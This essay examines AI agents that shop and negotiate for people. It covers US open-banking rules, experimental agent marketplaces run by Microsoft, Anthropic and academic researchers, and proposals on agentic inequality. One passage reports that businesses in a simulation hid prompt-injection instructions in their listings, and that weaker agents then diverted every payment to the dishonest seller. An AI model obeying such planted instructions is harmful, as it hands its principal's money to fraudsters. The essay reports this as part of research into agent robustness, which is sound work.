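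The section had little practical effect until October 2024, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to carry it out. The rule required banks to offer authorised companies an interface to customers' data, so that customers would not need to share their passwords. The customer had to give express permission, which lasted at most a year, and the company could collect only what it reasonably needed for the service the customer had asked for. The bank could refuse access on reasonable security grounds but could not charge for the data.

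The rule covered information, including the details needed to set up a payment, but gave companies no general right to operate an account. It would cover an agent that compares a customer's interest rates, but not the kind Barnum described, which logs in and moves the money.

A banking trade group and a Kentucky bank sued as soon as the rule came out. Under new leadership, the CFPB told the court in May 2025 that the rule was unlawful, then decided in July to rewrite it. It asked for comments on who counts as a customer's representative, whether banks may charge fees, and how to protect security and privacy. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency finished reconsidering it. The statute remains in force, but the order suspended the rule's compliance deadlines and its ban on fees. The largest banks would have had to comply first,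 in 2026.

Banks began setting prices before the outcome was known. In July 2025 JPMorgan told data aggregators, the companies that connect apps to banks, that it would start charging them. In September Plaid, one of the largest, agreed to pay. JPMorgan argued that it had spent heavily on a secure interface that others profited from. According to an internal memo reported by CNBC, aggregators made 1.89 billion requests in June 2025, and customers had started only 13% of them. The aggregators and the apps replied that the information belongs to the customer, and that a bank can use a high fee to stop customers from taking their business to a competitor.

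Both arguments have merit, and a compromise may be possible. About 250 million of the month's requests, or 13%, came from customers who were doing something at the time, and about 1.6 billion came from software running in the background. A bank could answer the customers' requests for free and charge for the rest at cost. That would pay for the load without making customers pay to leave.

European law already makes a similar distinction between what software does at a customer's request and what it does alone. Licensed companies may read a customer's payment account and start payments from it with the customer's consent, and the bank may not require a contract with them first. While the customer is actively requesting information, the company may fetch it as often as necessary. Otherwise, it may do so up to four times in 24 hours, unless the bank and the customer agree to more.

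Shops could not simply copy these rules, because banks know who their customers are, regulators license the companies that connect to banks, and people have a stronger claim to own their account records than to own Amazon's product pages. A customer's order history and saved basket are closer to bank records, so a right of access for agents could reasonably start with those.

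## Experimental marketplaces run by AI agents

If shops admit customers' agents, many sales will take place between two agents. Anthropic has already held two small markets in which agents traded its employees' belongings, and researchers at Microsoft and several universities have simulated others. The results give an early idea of how much people gain when their agent is faster or runs on a better model than the other party's agent.

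### When the fastest reply wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets for restaurant meals and for contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented, each with its own agent. If a customer wants crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, for example, the customer's agent searches a list of restaurants, messages some of them, receives offers and pays for one.

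The researchers valued an order that met every requirement at twice its average price, then subtracted what the customer paid. If a meal costs $20 on average, a customer who pays $17 comes out $23 ahead, and one who pays $22 comes out $18 ahead. If the customer required live music and the restaurant has none, the meal is worth $0 and the customer loses what they paid.

When the search returned only the three businesses that best suited the customer, agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got customers close to the best possible result. But the agents seldom compared offers. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time, and Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, but it still accepted the first offer 4.5 times as often as the third (60%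 versus 13.3%).

When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that an agent with a long list contacts more unsuitable businesses, whose poor offers may then arrive first.

A business could buy this advantage cheaply. Suppose three equally good restaurants compete for a customer, and each would make $5 on the order. At the rates in the mildest case, moving from third to first raises a restaurant's expected profit from 67 cents to $3. If its agent reads 1,000 tokens and writes 300 to make an offer, the offer costs 2 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra at the standard price and 4 cents in the fast tier. So all three restaurants would pay for speed, and none would gain on the others.

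The experiment tested models from 2025, and newer ones may wait longer before accepting an offer. The researchers recorded which offers the agents took, not how much their customers lost as a result. The agents also had no chance to learn from earlier purchases, whereas a real customer who kept overpaying might switch to another agent or tell it to wait.

### Whether batches protect slow traders

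A market could also collect offers until a deadline and release them together, much as a batch auction does with stock orders. Chen and colleagues simulated such a rule in a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Their contracts concerned whether a particular dataset would come out within 12 days.

Each simulated market, called a world, had 30 traders. Ten had strong agents and ten had weak ones, which read the evidence less accurately and counted repeated reports as new. The other ten were slow traders who had no agent, knew only what they had found out privately, and traded in 30% of the rounds.

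Under continuous trading, the agents acted before the slow traders in every round. If news raises the fair price of a contract from 50 to 70, the agents buy first and push the price up, so a slow buyer pays nearly 70. Under batch clearing, everyone who trades in the round gets the same price.

Across 40 simulated worlds, batch clearing moved the slow traders from an average loss of 3.4 to an average gain of 9.2, in the simulation's own units. When the researchers removed the slow traders, batch clearing no longer changed the results. An exchange that tested batch clearing with only software traders would therefore have concluded that it made no difference.

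Batch clearing did not protect slow traders when Claude models read the news. For six of the worlds, the researchers wrote up the evidence as news items and had Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 estimate how likely each dataset was to come out. Batch clearing still improved the market's overall score, which mainly rewards accurate prices, in all six worlds, but it slightly reduced the slow traders' profit, by 0.83 ± 0.63.

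Chen and colleagues explain that the Claude models made more moderate estimates than the stylised agents, so they no longer traded far ahead of the slow traders. That left little advantage for batches to remove. This part covered only six worlds, and the researchers treat it as a pilot. The models only read the news, while a program placed the trades. The slow traders were programs too, so neither version shows how people would behave or fare under either rule.

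### What a stronger agent is worth

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each had $100 to spend. Their agents then advertised and haggled on the company's messaging system, without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

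The researchers also ran three parallel copies of the market for study only. In the real market and one copy, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two copies, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. This let the researchers compare how the same belongings sold under different models.

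In one case, an agent running Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an agent running Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Most differences were smaller, and among 44 items sold once with each model, Opus agents got $3.64 more on average. The two price estimates in the table use deals from all four markets and adjust for the buyer's model as well as the seller's. The other rows compare only the two mixed markets.

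| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more | Yes |
| Chance that an item sells | 7 percentage points higher | No, but close |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | No |

The price effects are small in dollars, but the median item cost only $12. People in the real market averaged 5.4 deals each. Over that many deals, a weaker agent would have cost its principal about $14, or 14% of the $100 budget.

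The bike's owner gained $27 from having the stronger agent, and the buyer paid it. If both sides have equally strong agents, these gains and losses should roughly cancel out. The extra deals, however, can benefit both sides, because those trades would not otherwise have happened. Anthropic did not run a market in which everyone had Haiku, so the experiment cannot show whether equal but weaker agents would have made fewer deals.

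Anthropic sells both models and charges more for the stronger one, so it gains if customers believe the stronger model is worth the higher price. Others can check its findings because it has published its data and full statistical results. The participants were volunteers bargaining with colleagues, and a company trying to profit from strangers might exploit a weak agent much more.

In the Microsoft simulation, some restaurants invented awards or hid instructions to agents in their descriptions, a form of prompt injection. These tactics had little effect on agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Someone represented by a weak agent could therefore lose much more than a few dollars on a deal.

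How much more a better model earns also depends on the market's rules. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, a monitor program gathered evidence about each dataset. When the market paid the monitor only for new evidence, traders represented by Sonnet earned 12.5 ± 2.6 more than those represented by Haiku. When the market paid for every report, including repeats, the gap was 2.9 ± 3.9, which could easily be zero. The researchers did not establish why the gaps differed.

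Paying for every report narrowed the gap between strong and weak agents, but in the larger simulation without language models it also raised the number of contracts settled wrongly from 0.80 to 2.22 per world. A rule can make agents more equal by making the whole market work less well.

People in Project Deal could not make up for a weak model by giving it tougher instructions. The researchers found no clear advantage for participants who asked for hard bargaining, after accounting for the higher prices those participants initially asked. Anthropic notes some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompts and demographic characteristics affect how well their agents perform.

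### What principals notice, and what agents know

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as balanced. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages could conceal unfair deals, since ratings of 2 and 6 also average 4, but reported satisfaction showed no clear difference either.

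The researchers also showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rank them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result, a split that chance could easily produce. A customer in an ordinary market would see only one result, making it even harder to tell whether another model would have done better.

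Alternatively, people may have noticed but not minded. Shahidi and colleagues expect demand for agents to depend on how people weigh the quality of decisions against the effort saved. Someone who has wanted for a year to get rid of a broken bike may be happy with $38. In Anthropic's survey, 46% of participants said they would pay for a service like this.

The two readings have different consequences. People who accept a worse price to save effort have made a choice, but those who do not know they got a worse price cannot correct it and have no reason to switch agents, so companies feel less pressure to improve the weak ones. Brokers' customers similarly cannot see how their broker handles its own orders.

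An agent that bargains well can still get its principal the wrong thing. In Project Deal, one agent bought a snowboard identical to the one its principal already owned. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, studied this problem. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each employee also ranked ten books, so the researchers could check how well each agent understood its principal's tastes.

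The agents' rankings agreed with their principals' on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. That is fair for a five-minute conversation, but a weak basis for choosing someone's book.

Chen and colleagues report that the 201 people in the experiment ended at 0.55, measured by their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable. Imprecise knowledge of their preferences accounted for 85% of the shortfall. If the causes simply add up, perfect knowledge with the same trading would have raised the result to about 0.84, while perfect trading with the same knowledge would have raised it only to 0.60.

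Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in the earlier experiment, the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. A better model may therefore win better terms, but most of the potential gain would have come from agents knowing their principals better.

No one in these experiments bargained directly against an agent, so the results do not show whether people or agents trade better. People have the advantage of knowing their own tastes. Agents can handle far more offers than a person would have patience for, and they sold things few people would bother to haggle over, such as 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Part of the benefit is therefore trade that would not otherwise have happened, which a contest between a person and an agent over one item would not measure.

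### The argument about agentic inequality

Sharp and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for the differences in power and opportunity that arise when some people have more or better agents than others. They think it differs from earlier gaps, such as those in internet access, in two ways. An agent can carry out a whole task, so a person who can afford a hundred of them is no longer limited by their own time. Agents also compete directly with one another, so one person's better agent can leave someone else worse off.

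Project Deal supports the claim about competition, since better agents won money from worse ones. The four experiments provide no evidence about the effect of having more than one agent, because each principal had only one.

The gap could grow by itself. Sharp and colleagues expect companies to sell basic agents cheaply to almost everyone while charging more for better planning, more tools and larger teams of agents. A company with a lot of data can build a better agent, which attracts more customers and brings in more data. But costs are falling, and for many tasks, such as renewing a driving licence, a stronger model may add little.

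Societies already accept that some people can afford better lawyers and financial advisers than others, so it is not obvious that agents need stricter rules. Sharp and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and leave open whether agents' power and scale call for a more demanding standard. Scale is the better reason, because a lawyer can take only so many cases, while a company can run the same negotiating agent against a million customers at once. The comparison with lawyers also supports some public provision of agents, since many countries pay for the legal defence of people who cannot afford it.

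Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, also warn that markets run by agents could worsen inequality, and consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. An auction can stop the fastest agent from winning automatically, but it favours whoever has the most to spend. Anthropic avoided that problem by giving every participant the same $100, whereas participants in ordinary markets have unequal budgets.

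### Giving everyone an agent

Sharp and colleagues discuss a more direct remedy, "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to a basic level of help from AI agents. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. The law could also require the agent to act only in its user's interest, as it requires of some professional advisers.

They see several ways for such policies to go wrong. A government that chose one company to serve everyone could lock people in and weaken competition. Heavy obligations might lead developers to withdraw from small countries, leaving some people with no agent. Capping agents' power could hold back useful innovation. Governments that act early must guess what the problem will be, and those that wait may find the inequality entrenched.

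Cost is another constraint. At $1 each, as in the earlier GPT-6.2 Astra example, ten tasks a month for 50 million adults would cost $6 billion a year. A government could negotiate a discount or use a cheaper model, but the experiments suggest that a cheaper model can cost its users money.

Nobody could trade in Project Deal without an agent, so even a free agent as weak as Haiku would have let people take part. It would also have left them about $14 behind people with Opus. A fixed minimum standard would secure access, but the agents on the other side would keep improving. If the purpose is fair bargaining, the standard has to keep up with the agents sellers use, and its cost will change with them.

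People did not detect weaker agents, so someone else would have to test them. A regulator or consumer group could copy Anthropic's method and have several agents sell the same goods to the same buyers, then publish the prices. It would also need to test whether fake awards and hidden instructions fool the agents, since an agent that haggles well may still pay a fraudster.

Giving everyone the same model would not produce equal results, because some people will explain what they want more fully than others, and the main thing agents lacked in Project Swap was information. A public service could hold longer interviews, ask before buying, and offer human help to people who find the conversation hard, but each of these would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save. An agent with detailed information about a buyer also has the buyer's maximum price, which is a strong reason to forbid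 it from serving the seller as well.

Chen and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. If the same holds for shopping or negotiating, a provider cannot assume that asking the principal to approve each decision will lead to better results. The provider would have to compare results with and without that step.

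Giving every customer in the Microsoft simulation the same agent would do little about the race to reply first, because the quickest restaurant would still get most of the orders. But a public agent could help if it always collected offers for, say, 30 seconds before choosing. A restaurant would then gain nothing from the agent's users by replying in one second instead of 20. Once enough people used the agent, restaurants would no longer find the fast tier worth paying for, and customers would wait only half a minute.
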